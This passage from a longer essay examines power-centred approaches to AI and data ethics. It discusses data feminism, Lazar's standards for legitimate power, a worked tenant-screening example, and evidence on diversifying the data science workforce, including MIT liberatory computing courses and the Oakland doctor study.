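The difference between fairness and equity is the easiest to apply. D'Ignazio and Klein say equality is measured from the present, so people who are already ahead stay ahead. Black babies in the United States die at twice the rate of white babies, and a health department that spent the same amount on each baby would probably leave much of that gap in place. Equity means considering how the gap arose and spending more where the need is greater.

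Making up for past exclusion becomes more controversial when places are limited. The designer Sasha Costanza-Chock suggests that a fair entering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which excluded women for decades, might be 90% women and people of colour. This would make up for the exclusion at the level of groups. But most of the women MIT turned away would gain nothing, and the young white men who lost places would not be the people who excluded them. Supporters could argue that today's applicants still gain or lose from that exclusion, but they would need evidence of its present effects, and the argument wouldn't justify the figure of 90%.

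D'Ignazio and Klein accept that the concepts in the left column may be useful, but the label "secure power" is a claim about the effect of using them. Their own chapter contains a counterexample. ProPublica's investigation was about bias and unequal errors, and D'Ignazio and Klein credit it with prompting a New York City law in 2018 that set up a task force on the city's algorithms. The journalists used the left column's vocabulary to pressure a powerful institution.

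*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) tries to bring Kalluri's question into product teams. It recommends teaching product managers how imbalances of power cause harm, and encouraging staff to discuss what their company should refuse to do. It argues for moving away from "bias" partly because the word has so many mathematical definitions that engineers may find it unworkable. "Power" has a similar problem, since philosophers disagree about whether it is an ability or a relationship, whether it has to be intentional, and whether a social structure can have it.

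### Do the principles already aim at emancipation?

The philosopher Rosalie Waelen argues that these critics and the people who write AI principles want the same thing. Waelen distinguishes power to do something from power over somebody. On this account, transparency, privacy and autonomy increase people's power to understand and control what happens to them, while justice, responsibility and trust protect people from the power of others. In Waelen's reading, AI guidelines have always been implicitly about empowerment and emancipation.

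Waelen thinks this also answers Mittelstadt's complaint that AI developers have no common aim, because protecting human emancipation can be that aim. But it answers only part of the complaint. Mittelstadt argued that developers, their employers and the people affected have different interests, and that no duty makes the developer put the affected people first. Finding a shared purpose in the documents doesn't change whom the developer works for. Waelen accepts that the principles are too abstract and often leave out social and political context, and recommends analyzing power to find problems that a checklist would miss.

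The critics' own frameworks, including data feminism and the *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, are also lists of principles. "Challenge power" is no more specific than "be fair", and no professional body can punish a data scientist who ignores it. Mittelstadt's objections about vagueness and enforcement therefore apply to feminist data ethics as much as to a company's code. Its supporters can still say that their list directs attention to a better question, but they need institutions to enforce the answer just as everyone else does. (Care ethicists go further and doubt that general principles are the right place to start.)

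### When is power justified?

Kalluri's question also needs a second question alongside it, because some shifts of power are bad and some people should have power over others. For example, a judge can order a violent husband to stay away from his wife, and few people would want the judge to lose that power.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses "power" more narrowly than D'Ignazio and Klein do. He defines it as a relationship between agents in which one can significantly affect another's interests, options, beliefs or desires, but the other cannot do the same in return. He treats social structures as a source of this power. He measures it by how strongly it affects someone, how much of their life it covers, and how many people are subject to the same holder.

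Such power isn't necessarily wrong, but Lazar thinks it always needs justifying. It can limit people's freedom, it places one person above another, and it can prevent a community from shaping its own life. He sets three standards:

- What: the holder must use the power for justified ends.
- How: the holder must follow proper procedures. People should get consistent treatment and an explanation, and be able to contest a decision. Someone should be able to remove a holder who persistently abuses the position.
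- Who: the holder must have the authority to use it.

Lazar argues that maximising benefit or following a list of AI principles usually deals only with the "what". That is slightly unfair to Floridi and Cowls, whose principle of explicability covers part of the "how". Neither approach does much about the "who". No voter or legislature authorised the chief executive of Northpointe, the company that made Compas, to choose one definition of fairness over another, but Lazar notes that the executive could do so and affect thousands of court cases across the United States.

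Lazar's best example comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps to help trace infected people's contacts, which might have meant a central database of who had met whom. The apps would work well only with Google's and Apple's cooperation, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but couldn't support manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that two companies made the choice for everyone, when it belonged to democratic health authorities. He doesn't say that they weighed privacy and health wrongly.

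This case is difficult for anyone who judges a system only by which way it shifts power. Many people would be glad that the companies' design kept a powerful surveillance tool from governments, but the design also confirmed that governments needed the companies' permission. Someone who approved of the first effect and objected to the second would need all three of Lazar's standards to explain why.

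It also matters who loses power. Suppose the residents of a poor neighbourhood get control of its street cameras from the police and use them to drive away people sleeping rough. Power has moved from a strong institution to a weaker group, but the people who lose most had even less power than the residents. This would fail Kalluri's standard, which favours the least powerful, but a project team that looked only at the police and the residents would count it as a success.

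### Who decides which shifts are legitimate?

Mühlhoff makes the most recent book-length case for putting power at the centre of AI ethics. Like Kasy, he thinks individual choices can't protect people from predictions that companies make with other people's data. He adds that the harm to each person may be small even when the total is large. He therefore follows the political philosopher Iris Marion Young in arguing for collective responsibility. In his view, users don't individually cause the harm, but together they make it possible, so they should act together politically to prevent it.

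In Mühlhoff's two-step manifesto, people should first examine whose interests a technology serves, who gains power, who is exploited, who gets heard and which business model pays for it. Only then should they judge it and demand regulation. This order has a clear advantage over starting from a principle, because people look at the buyer and the business before they argue about the software. But answering these questions identifies a shift of power without establishing whether it is justified. Mühlhoff also says he is writing more to build alliances with sympathetic readers than to win over sceptics, so someone who doesn't already share his concerns will find fewer arguments for the judgements in the second step.

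He wants those judgements to come from open public debate and a democratic state. Lazar similarly thinks that the more important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from the people it serves. Monroe-White would instead have marginalised communities make decisions about data. These answers conflict whenever a majority is comfortable with a system that mainly affects a minority.

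Risk scores in court are a hard case for all of them. Defendants have the most to lose from a bad score, but few people would let defendants alone decide how courts assess them, since victims and neighbours have a stake too. Letting all voters decide is more democratic in the ordinary sense, but most voters will never receive a score, so a harsh tool does them little harm. The state, which is supposed to restrain the tool, also runs the jail.

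One way to reduce the conflict is to divide the decision. A legislature could decide whether courts may use forecasts at all. The communities with the most arrests could veto the data used in them, since they know best what the arrest records leave out. Each defendant could have a right to see the score, get an explanation and challenge it before a judge. That right would protect an unpopular minority even when it loses the vote, which is a good reason to take how decisions are made as seriously as who makes them. But the majority could take the right away unless a constitution or a court prevented it.

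## What does data feminism ask a practitioner to do?

A data scientist can accept that power matters and still not know what to change in a project. In their short statement of the seven principles, D'Ignazio and Klein call them "concrete steps to action" and add that a project can be feminist in content (its subject), form (how it presents data) or process (who takes part). In *Data Feminism for AI* (2024), they restated each principle for AI and discussed adding two more.

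### Examine power and challenge power

D'Ignazio and Klein want a team to examine power by first asking who does the work and who gets pushed out, who benefits and who suffers harm or neglect, and whose priorities become products. The answers can change what the team measures. In the United States, Black women are over three times as likely as white women to die from causes related to pregnancy or childbirth. In 2018, USA Today found that the country had long tracked hip replacements and heart attacks but had no national system for tracking complications in childbirth. A team that began with the available databases could easily have missed the problem.

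In the 2024 version, Klein and D'Ignazio put much more emphasis on money. They argue that companies have captured AI research almost completely since the book came out, so a team should also ask who profits. They want people to evaluate a system before anyone uses it and to include an intersectional analysis of power.

Challenging power means acting on the answers. D'Ignazio and Klein suggest four ways to start: collect missing data, analyse data for unequal outcomes, imagine a better aim than fairness, and teach. Warren's group in Detroit gathered its evidence for people in authority, but D'Ignazio and Klein warn that such people can always ask for more or cleaner data if they don't want to act. Before collecting more data, a team should work out who still needs convincing and whether a campaign would achieve more than another chart. Statistics about suffering can also make a group look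 helpless. Data2X, a nonprofit that works on gender data, responded by publishing an example from Uruguay that measured women's unseen contributions to the economy.

For AI, Klein and D'Ignazio point to an Indigenous-led group in New Zealand that is training speech-recognition software to help revive the Māori language, and to the Worker Info Exchange, which pools rideshare drivers' data so that drivers can ask questions about their employers. Klein and D'Ignazio also want teams to consider not building a system at all, because counting people can put them in danger.

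### Categories, feelings and maps

The principle "rethink binaries and hierarchies" applies to the categories in a form or a model. In 2014 Facebook expanded its gender options from two to more than fifty, and a year later it replaced them with a blank text field. D'Ignazio and Klein report that the researcher Rena Bivens found that the company still sorted users into male and female for its advertisers. So a team has to check how the software uses an answer as well as which answers the form allows.

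Data feminists accept that nobody can use data without some categories, so they ask practitioners to work out which characteristic a project needs. A clinic that wants to invite people for cervical screening needs to know who has a cervix, and a gender box doesn't record that.

In 2024 Klein and D'Ignazio applied the principle to software that claims to measure emotion, employability or criminality. They also write that nobody can "detect" sex or gender, because neither is a fixed, natural property. Many people would dispute that about sex, but a team can act on the weaker claim that a guess from a photograph isn't the person's own answer. *Gender Shades* showed how often such guesses were wrong.

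"Elevate emotion and embodiment" means treating people's feelings and bodily experience as sources of knowledge. It also affects how a team presents results. A review in American Scientist sums up part of the idea as a reminder that "unemotional visualizations are not neutral", though not every chart has to provoke strong emotion. One of D'Ignazio and Klein's examples is a map of Canada by Margaret Pearce, a cartographer and member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, who spent 15 months collecting Indigenous place names. She used the same paper size, fold, scale and projection as the government's own map so that hers would look equally official. At that scale, one millimetre covers five kilometres, which keeps the exact sites private. Pearce asked the communities for permission to use each name, and she asks again whenever someone reproduces the map.

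The 2024 restatement is mostly about whose warnings people believe. Klein and D'Ignazio say that teams led by Black women documented misogyny, racism and scenes of rape in LAION, a collection of images and text for training AI. They say the people who ran LAION took note only after white researchers at Stanford repeated the work. A second study normally makes a finding more credible, whoever does it, so we can't tell from this case how much the researchers' race mattered. Still, a team could decide in advance to investigate the first well-documented complaint.

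### Where the data came from and who made them

"Embrace pluralism" means combining several perspectives and giving priority to local, Indigenous and experiential knowledge. D'Ignazio and Klein use a dispute over eviction records to show how this can affect the choice of data. The Eviction Lab at Princeton University asked the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, a San Francisco collective, for its records to help build a national database. The collective wanted to know how the lab would keep the records from landlords. The lab bought lower-quality data from a real estate broker instead of continuing the conversation. People from the collective and its allies later wrote that local groups had found three times as many evictions in California as the lab showed.

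D'Ignazio and Klein think the lab put speed and national coverage ahead of trust and local accuracy. The lab's director, Matthew Desmond, replied that finding out whether Chicago evicts more people than Boston requires comparable data from both cities. He has a point, because if activists count carefully in California and nobody does in Texas, California will look worse relative to Texas than it is. But the lab could have used the local count to estimate how much its national figures missed, and for that it needed the collective's cooperation.

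People affected by large AI models find it harder to take part early in their development, because few organisations can afford to train one. Klein and D'Ignazio recommend the approach of Maria Antoniak and colleagues, who asked pregnant people and healthcare providers about their ideas and fears before anyone built a pregnancy chatbot, and used the answers to produce a set of values for later designers. Klein and D'Ignazio also warn that a team can consult people too late to change anything, or take their knowledge and give little back.

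To "consider context", a team finds out how a dataset was created. D'Ignazio and Klein recommend the data scientist Heather Krause's "data biography", which explains where the data came from, who collected them, when, how and why. In 2014 the news site FiveThirtyEight wrote about kidnappings in Nigeria using GDELT, a database of events in the news. Erin Simpson pointed out that a count of 649 kidnappings in four months was actually a count of news stories about kidnappings. Such a count can include the same crime dozens of times and miss many crimes that were never reported in the news.

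Klein and D'Ignazio want similar records for AI training data, partly because users can rarely trace a model's output to its sources. They extend "context" to the history and uses of the technology, including military funding and drone strikes. An engineer could use this principle to decide how to document a dataset and whether to take a contract.

"Make labour visible" means crediting and valuing everyone who worked on a project. The Ship Map, an interactive display of a year of merchant shipping, depended on 75 researchers at one company who assembled and checked the data, according to D'Ignazio and Klein. In 2024 they moved the emphasis to pay and bargaining power. They praise the 2023 strikes in which American screenwriters and actors won limits on the use of AI to revise scripts and copy performers' likenesses. This improves on the original principle, because being credited doesn't raise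 anyone's wages.

### The environment and consent

The first possible addition concerns the environment. Klein and D'Ignazio argue that AI mainly benefits well-off users in richer countries, while people in poorer countries suffer more of the damage from climate change. They suggest drawing on Indigenous feminists in Latin America who treat the body and the land as one connected system. In practice, a team would have to weigh how much energy and water a model uses and consider a smaller one. Klein and D'Ignazio report that an average Meta data centre uses as much electricity as 150,000 average homes, but a team can't work out its own project's share from that figure. It would need to estimate the energy and water used to train and run its own model, and have some idea of where they come from.

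The other addition concerns consent. It starts from a definition by Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health organisation, which says consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Sexual deepfakes plainly violate this standard. So does the use of much of the data that large models are trained on, because people who posted family photos years ago didn't agree to that specific use. Reversibility is especially difficult, since deleting a photo from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

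Klein and D'Ignazio have doubts about consent themselves. They cite feminist critics who find the idea too individual, simple and binary, and who object to its stereotype of aggressive men and gatekeeping women. They think an expanded version might still help, such as "queer, collective and/or interdependent consent", but don't explain how a group would give or withdraw it. This omission is serious for data work because one person's refusal gives that person little protection, as Kasy's insurer example showed.

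### A tenant-screening tool from start to finish

Klein and D'Ignazio use automated tenant screening as an example of predictive AI. Companies use eviction records, arrest records and credit scores to rate how likely an applicant is to pay the rent. Klein and D'Ignazio say the records are poor because courts and other bodies publish them inconsistently, and because racial inequality runs through American housing. They conclude that screening disproportionately harms people of colour. They don't give error rates, so the numbers below are invented to show how the principles would work.

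A landlord wants to predict which applicants will pay their rent. If the team examines power, it will notice that landlords can learn a great deal about applicants, while applicants can hardly find out whether a landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs. Klein and D'Ignazio want designers to build tools for tenants. A team that fully agreed would drop the forecast and build a database of landlords. A more cautious team could keep the forecast but use it to find applicants who would need a payment plan to keep their home.

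After writing a data biography, a practitioner would probably remove the arrest records, since an arrest doesn't show that someone committed a crime, let alone that they will miss the rent. The practitioner would also need to sort eviction records by cause, because a tool that treated every eviction alike could penalise tenants who had never missed a payment. In San Francisco, for example, landlords have used a state law, the Ellis Act, almost five thousand times since 1994 to evict tenants on the grounds that the landlord is leaving the rental business. Asking applicants for consent doesn't solve this, because someone who needs a home can't freely refuse screening when every landlord requires it.

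Court cases depend partly on landlords' choices, so they can mislead a team that uses them to label tenants as risky. For example, if two landlords each have 100 tenants and ten in each building fall a month behind, one landlord might take all ten to court while the other agrees payment plans with eight and takes two to court. The first building's tenants would then look five times as risky, although both groups behaved in the same way. Tenants or housing lawyers could quickly tell the team this. Unpaid rent would be a better label, but landlords hold those records, and only for the people they accepted.

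Many landlords would like a tenant-screening model to return a simple "accept" or "decline". A team that questions binaries would also show how close the score was to the cut-off and what it depended on, so that a landlord could see when a single court case from eight years ago had determined the result. The team would also pay staff for enough time to check whether a record belongs to the applicant or to someone else with the same name. The environmental principle would change little, because a model that scores people from a few records can run on an ordinary computer.

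In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 900 would pay rent reliably and 100 wouldn't. The tool rejects 50 of the unreliable applicants and 100 of the reliable ones. Among the 850 people it accepts, the share who miss rent falls from 10% to about 6%, which pleases the landlords. But two-thirds of the people it rejected would have paid. When several people apply for each flat, rejecting a reliable applicant costs the landlord almost nothing, because another reliable applicant will take the flat. The company that sells the tool therefore has little commercial reason to reduce these errors.

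If correcting a tenant-screening report takes two weeks and the flat goes to someone else in two days, the right to a correction won't get the applicant that flat. The team could show applicants their reports before landlords see them, or require landlords to hold the flat during a dispute. Landlords would dislike both options and might buy a competitor's product. A law that applied to every screening company would work better than voluntary changes by one team.

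As with risk scores in court, anyone who wants to ban automated tenant screening has to consider what landlords would do without it. A small landlord with a mortgage may not survive six months of unpaid rent. Without screening tools, landlords might ask for larger deposits, or judge applicants by accent and appearance. Klein and D'Ignazio don't compare automated screening with these alternatives.

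### When the principles conflict

A team that embraces pluralism would listen to landlords as well as tenants, because landlords have direct experience of unpaid rent. But landlords are also likely to bring lawyers to meetings, so a team that wants to challenge power has a reason to limit their influence. D'Ignazio and Klein partly resolve this conflict by saying that pluralism doesn't give every claim equal weight, and that designers should begin with the people at the margins. That settles whom to hear first, but it doesn't help much when tenants disagree, for example when some want their landlord to screen new neighbors and others don't.

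The team could reasonably use a group's evidence without giving that group authority over decisions. For example, it could accept a landlord's figures on missed rent, if they prove accurate, without giving landlords a veto over the appeal process.

Making labour visible can conflict with protecting workers. In the Atlas of Caregiving project, people who looked after chronically ill relatives wore heart-rate monitors and cameras that took a picture every fifteen minutes. D’Ignazio and Klein report that some of them came to recognise how much work they did. The same equipment would be a surveillance system if an agency put it on its paid carers. Adding context causes a similar problem, since a detailed account of an eviction is more informative than a dot on a map but makes the tenant easier to identify. The principles aren't ranked, so a team has to judge each case by who will see the information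 and what they could do with it.

### How does a team know when it has done enough?

D'Ignazio and Klein suggest judging a project by how much trust it built, how well powerful people shared their resources, how much each side learned, how much the participants changed and what future work it inspired. They insist that people can measure these things, though they admit the measures are "a little more squishy" than the usual ones and don't say how much trust is enough.

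They did set numerical targets for their own book, and then asked a research assistant, Isabel Carter, to audit it.

| What they counted | Target | First draft | Final manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminist scholarship by people of colour | 75% | 36% | 32% |
| Feminist data projects led by people of colour | 75% | 49% | 42% |
| Citations and examples from women and nonbinary people | 75% | 67% | 62% |
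| Projects from the Global South | 30% | 8.5% | 7% |
| Projects featuring people directly affected | 50% | 49% | 34% |
| Projects from outside universities | 50% | 88% | 78% |

D'Ignazio and Klein missed five of these six targets, and all six figures fell between the draft and the final version. They explain that they didn't keep count while revising, partly because they didn't want to choose people just for their identities. They also added many scholarly references to support their claims, and relied on ones they already knew. References to scholarship and projects by people of colour rose from 92 to 243, but those by white people rose from 136 to 475.

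D'Ignazio and Klein deserve credit for publishing the audit. It also shows that a target has little effect when missing it has no consequences, even on people who sincerely want to meet it. D'Ignazio and Klein wish they had planned another round of revision after the count. A screening team could learn from that by deciding before launch what error rate would stop the release and who could order the stop. The team could use the principles to choose what to count, but it would have to set the limit itself.

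D'Ignazio and Klein offer a stricter test, a list of features that distinguish work for co-liberation from ordinary "data for good" projects. For example, members of minoritised groups lead the work and manage the money, and the community owns the data. Nearly every commercial screening company would fail this test. But they also approve of some work that falls short of full change, such as Alia, an app from the National Domestic Workers Alliance that lets a cleaner's clients pay into a fund for benefits such as paid time off. They call it harm reduction, and think the alliance should keep campaigning for benefits that cover everyone.

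### Does the advice depend on opposing capitalism?

In 2024 Klein and D'Ignazio argued that capitalism depends on preserving unequal power and called for a "feminist, anti-capitalist approach to AI". Most of their practical advice doesn't depend on this view of capitalism. Someone who thinks markets work well can still check where eviction records came from, talk to tenants, pay data workers properly and test a model before selling it.

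The economic analysis is more useful for explaining why companies often don't do these things. In the screening example, the landlord benefits from the tool, while its mistakes harm the rejected applicants. Klein and D'Ignazio call such harms "externalities", a term from economics. Mainstream economists would agree about the incentive and might recommend fines, liability or better competition. The anticapitalist argument, however, implies that such remedies will keep failing as long as the pursuit of profit directs the technology.

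That is a much bigger claim, and comparing companies with public bodies that do the same job could test part of it. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used health algorithms with the same flaw as the commercial ones, so removing the profit motive doesn't reliably remove a bad label. Several remedies that Klein and D'Ignazio support, including unions, regulation and publicly funded systems, already exist in capitalist countries.

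People inside large companies can also use the framework. While working at Microsoft, Le (2024) drew on the 2020 principles as a practical guide to analyse personal experiences of autism and ADHD in *I Am Human, Just Like You*. One conclusion was that disability is a moment of friction between someone's abilities and their surroundings. However, Le applied the principles to a life story and not to a product.

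### Are AI models "status quo machines"?

Klein and D'Ignazio call predictive and generative AI "status quo machines" that are excellent at reproducing existing conditions. They say this is mainly because the models learn from a past full of inequality and generate output from the centre of a probability distribution, where the most typical answers are.

The first reason is strong for tools like tenant screening. If a model learns to rate tenants of landlords who often sue as risky, other landlords will reject those tenants, who may then have to rent from the same sort of landlord again. The first reason also fits the chatbot stories about Maria, although later models wrote mostly female characters, which suggests that developers can change part of the pattern.

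The second reason is weaker. A model can produce unlikely answers, and people can use the good ones if they can recognise them. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. Developers can also train a model to give successful answers more often, so its typical output needn't be typical of the text it learned from.

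Results in mathematics have since shown that AI models can do more than repeat what people already know. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that people could verify the counterexample extremely quickly, but a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

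So "status quo machine" may still describe these models' social effects, even though it is wrong about what they can produce. Mathematicians can check a counterexample, but no similar check can show that a model has treated tenants fairly, and a model that solves a famous problem could still write stories full of stereotypes. New discoveries can also leave the distribution of power unchanged, or concentrate power further if a few companies own the models that make the discoveries.

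Klein and D'Ignazio describe ways to use predictions against the status quo. They cite the scholar Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, who points out that climate scientists forecast a hotter world so that people will act to prevent it. They also describe work led by Wonyoung So, who uses algorithms to estimate which policies would do most to close the wealth gap between Black and white American families. A city could use eviction forecasts the same way, by offering at-risk tenants a grant before their landlords go to court. It would also need to guarantee that it wouldn't share its list of at-risk tenants with landlords.

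## What does emancipatory data science ask of training and the profession?

D'Ignazio and Klein mostly advise people who already work with data, while Monroe-White focuses on who gets to do this work and how they learn it. In the 2022 paper, Monroe-White argues that a profession dominated by white and Asian men will keep producing data harms, and that universities can help change the profession by teaching data science in a way that attracts Black and Indigenous students.

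### Who is missing

Monroe-White's workforce figures come from Harnham, a recruitment company that surveys people in data jobs. TDWI (2022), a website for data professionals, reported racial figures from a later round of the survey with 9,500 respondents, and the business site Verdict (2023) reported the share of women from a round after that.

| Group | Share of US population | Share of US data scientists (Monroe-White) | Share of US data workers (later surveys) |
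|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 51% | 27% | 22% in 2023 |
| Latinx people | 19% | 6% | 6% in 2022 |
| Black people | 12% | 3% | 4% in 2022 |

Small changes between survey rounds may only reflect who answered. Harnham's *Diversity in Data Report 2023-2024* (2023) draws on about 6,500 people worldwide, so its American sample is smaller. According to The Global Recruiter's *Female Candidates Fall* (2023), women held 12% of entry-level data jobs in the United States that year, less than half their share the year before. The profession is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. But in all the surveys, Black and Latinx people have at most about a third of the data jobs they would have if jobs matched their share of the population.

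The usual route into the profession won't close this gap soon. Monroe-White cites figures showing that women's share of American undergraduate computing degrees fell from 28.5% in 1995 to 18.1% in 2014, and Black women's share from 5.1% to 2.6%. Of the minoritised students who earned a bachelor's degree in 2017, 85.6% studied something other than science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Monroe-White therefore wants to recruit students from subjects such as history, English and anthropology.

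### Why would a different workforce do less harm?

Monroe-White's argument begins with the equity ethic, or concern for social justice. Research on engineering and computing students suggests that those from marginalised backgrounds are likely to develop this ethic, because they have often experienced discrimination and recognise it when it happens to others. Data scientists with this concern would choose to work on problems such as human trafficking and algorithmic bias. They would also be able to spot biased datasets and algorithms and challenge them before anyone used them. Monroe-White concludes that this could reduce data harms.

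The first step is plausible as a claim about averages, but experience of discrimination can't be enough to prevent the harms. Asian Americans also face discrimination and are well represented in data science, and the harms happened anyway. The later steps need evidence about what data scientists do at work, but Monroe-White mostly cites research on doctors and teachers.

A simpler argument for opening up the profession is fairness. In a 2018 government forecast that Monroe-White cites, data science jobs grow about five times as fast as jobs overall. If schools and universities keep some groups out of a growing profession, that is unfair to those groups even if including them wouldn't improve any algorithms.

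### Teaching with liberatory datasets

Monroe-White's teaching programme adapts culturally relevant pedagogy, an approach developed by the education scholar Gloria Ladson-Billings. Teachers make students' cultural knowledge part of the course while teaching them the skills that the wider society rewards. Students would still learn standard tools such as Python, R and SQL, but they would practise on "liberatory" datasets about Black and Indigenous history and life. Monroe-White's examples include the slave-trade database Slave Voyages, an online map of racial terror lynchings, and Native Land, which maps Indigenous territories.

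In the slave-trade project Monroe-White imagines, a student would compare survival rates by ship, country of origin and destination. The student could then connect the routes to cultures that survivors' descendants created, such as the Gullah-Geechee culture of the south-eastern US coast, whose language and religion have roots in Sierra Leone and Benin.

The project would also teach ordinary statistics. Suppose 10% of the captives died on a 30-day voyage and 15% on a 60-day voyage. A larger share died on the longer voyage, but the average daily death rate was higher on the shorter one, about 0.33% against 0.25%. To decide which route was deadliest, a student has to choose between these measures, and has a reason to care about the answer.

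Other teachers have designed similar courses for all students. In *Reclaiming data science for just geographies*, Van Geene, Goncalves and colleagues (2026) describe a master's course in spatial data science that they developed over five years at universities in Western Europe. They think ethics teaching often stops once the data have been collected, so they ask students to consider inequality, participation and power at every stage of an analysis. For example, students who map official housing data may not realise that the data leave out informal settlements. Van Geene and colleagues also say that objectivity in data science is impossible, which goes further than Harding. The lesson doesn't depend on that claim, because a housing map that leaves out informal settlements is inaccurate whether or not objectivity is possible.

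### Emancipatory Artificial Intelligence

Monroe-White has since extended the programme to AI. Two presentations at a conference in Los Angeles in April 2026 describe the result, Emancipatory Artificial Intelligence. The first, *Teaching the Past to Build Equitable AI Futures with Emancipatory Artificial Intelligence*, lists three tenets. The second, *Emancipatory Data Science & Artificial Intelligence*, given two days later, adds a fourth, reflection.

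- Recognition: students learn to identify harms that AI does now. One example is "algorithmic misogynoir", in which an algorithm reproduces prejudice aimed specifically at Black women.
- Refusal: students reject accounts of AI that leave out its history. They might trace how science, the media and technology have made Black women both highly visible and invisible. (This is narrower than refusal in the sense of declining to supply data or build a system.)
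- Repair: students study people who used data to undo harm, such as Du Bois, or Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League after confronting racial bias in face recognition.
- Reflection: students use Afrofuturism, which imagines the future through Black history and culture, to think about what fairer AI would look like.

Students would learn this history together with technical material. One course might cover both the racial laws of the Jim Crow era and backpropagation, the method for adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors.

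"Repair" is the most ambitious of the tenets and also the least specific. Correcting the health algorithm's label would be repair in the ordinary sense, and a student would need statistics and access to the records to do it. Studying Buolamwini may inspire a student but doesn't itself repair anything. The framework synthesizes existing theory and history, so it gives teachers material for lessons but no results from a classroom.

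### What happened in the MIT courses?

The best-documented courses of this kind are at MIT. In *Liberatory Computing Framework*, Walker (2023) coined the term "liberatory computing" for teaching that gives Black students the skills and motivation to fight racism with computing. The framework builds on five aims from the education scholar Aaliyah El-Amin: a sound racial identity, an understanding of how oppression works, a sense of obligation to the group, an academic identity tied to liberation, and skills in activism.

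Walker, in *Liberatory Computing*, reports on two courses for high school students. In the first, 12 students of colour designed projects about racism. In the second, 24 students of African descent worked with community organisations around Boston. Walker, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Voices*, say the organisers planned to use the students' work in campaigns, such as for better policies on flooding in Black and low-income neighbourhoods. More students said in surveys after the second course than before it that data science could help combat racism. Walker's thesis adds that everyone interviewed wanted to keep using data activism, and that 12 of 17 students had specific ideas about how.

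The partnerships also changed what students studied. *Alleviating the Danger Of A Single Story Through Liberatory Computing Education* (2024) found more "desire-based research" in the second course, which includes a community's hopes and strengths as well as its suffering. This usefully corrects a syllabus built on slavery and lynching, which could leave students with the picture of helplessness that D'Ignazio and Klein warn about.

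Walker's team expanded the course in 2024. *Archaeology of Self* (Walker, Cruse and colleagues, 2025) describes 34 high school and college students who spent 120 hours over six weeks learning Python and analysing data for four organisations. Each student received $1,200. The students also used the Archaeology of Self, the education scholar Yolanda Sealey-Ruiz's method for examining how race, class, religion and gender have shaped one's beliefs.

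The researchers interviewed 28 of the students afterwards, for about 90 minutes each, and the share who reported a change depended a good deal on the question. Asked whether the project had affected how they saw their racial identity, 17 of 27 described a more positive view of their racial group, while the other ten said their outlook hadn't changed because they already felt secure. Asked more specifically how central race was to their identity, all but one said it had become more central. Of the 24 who answered a question about society's prejudice against African Americans, 13 had become more aware of it and 11 had not, typically because they already knew about it.

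Some students' reflections improved their analysis. One group interviewed Black women who had survived breast cancer, and a student noticed that most of them were fairly well off, so the sample didn't represent Black women in general. Another group studied ocean acidification and struggled to connect it to race because there was little research on the connection. Walker and colleagues take this as a sign that scientists in the area need more reflexivity. It could also mean that the course encouraged students to look for a racial disparity before they had evidence of one.

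The study had no comparison group and no interviews from before the course, so we can't tell how much the students changed or how much the Archaeology of Self contributed. A paid summer with motivated classmates might have had a similar effect. The people who coded the interviews had also mentored the students, who may have wanted to please them. The interviews covered identity and reflection, not whether the students could write better code or find more errors than students from an ordinary course. The researchers didn't follow the students into jobs, where any reduction in data harm would have to happen.

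### Black doctors and Black patients

Monroe-White cites a much stronger study for the claim that who provides a service matters. Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, recruited Black men at barbershops and flea markets around Oakland, California, and offered them a free health check. They randomly assigned each man to one of 14 male doctors, six of them Black and eight white or Asian. The analysis covers 637 men.

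Each patient first saw his doctor's photograph on a tablet and chose which tests he wanted. He then met the doctor and could change his mind. When they had seen only the photograph, men assigned to Black doctors chose about as many tests as the others. After the meeting, they were 18 percentage points more likely than the others to accept a preventive service. The effect was greatest for tests that needed blood, at 26 percentage points for cholesterol tests and 20 for diabetes tests.

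Alsan and colleagues think better communication explains most of this. Patients talked more about their health with Black doctors, although they rated non-Black doctors just as highly. With only fourteen doctors, a few very persuasive ones could have distorted the result, but it remained when the researchers dropped the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black doctor.

They also estimated that Black doctors could reduce the gap in deaths from cardiovascular disease between Black and white men by 19%. This projection assumes that men whose tests reveal a problem get and follow the recommended treatment, and that there are enough Black doctors. Black men are about 12% of American men but 3% of male doctors.

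City Journal disputes the study's methods and argues that matching patients and doctors by race would resegregate health care. That is a serious objection to compulsory matching, but medical schools can train more Black doctors without requiring patients to see a doctor of their own race.

The result transfers poorly to most data work, because the doctors had an effect only once they met their patients, and a data scientist may never meet anyone in the dataset. A patient scored by the health algorithm couldn't have talked to its developer or come to trust them. The study is more relevant to data work that involves conversation, such as interviewing people, asking for consent or explaining a result. One MIT student loved interviewing "the grannies and aunties" and felt they had told her group a great deal. A Black interviewer might well have got fuller answers from those women than a white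 one, and researchers could test that with an experiment like the one in Oakland.

### Are biased programmers or biased data to blame?

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (*Biased Programmers?*, 2020) tested the link between programmers and bias directly. About 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them from a university bootcamp, each built an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability from job application details. The engineers then applied their algorithms to 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew from an international test. To check for sex discrimination, the researchers also tested the algorithms on pairs of applicants identical except for sex.

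They randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Biased, because it left out some kinds of people | None |
| Representative | None |
| Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Biased | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the data |

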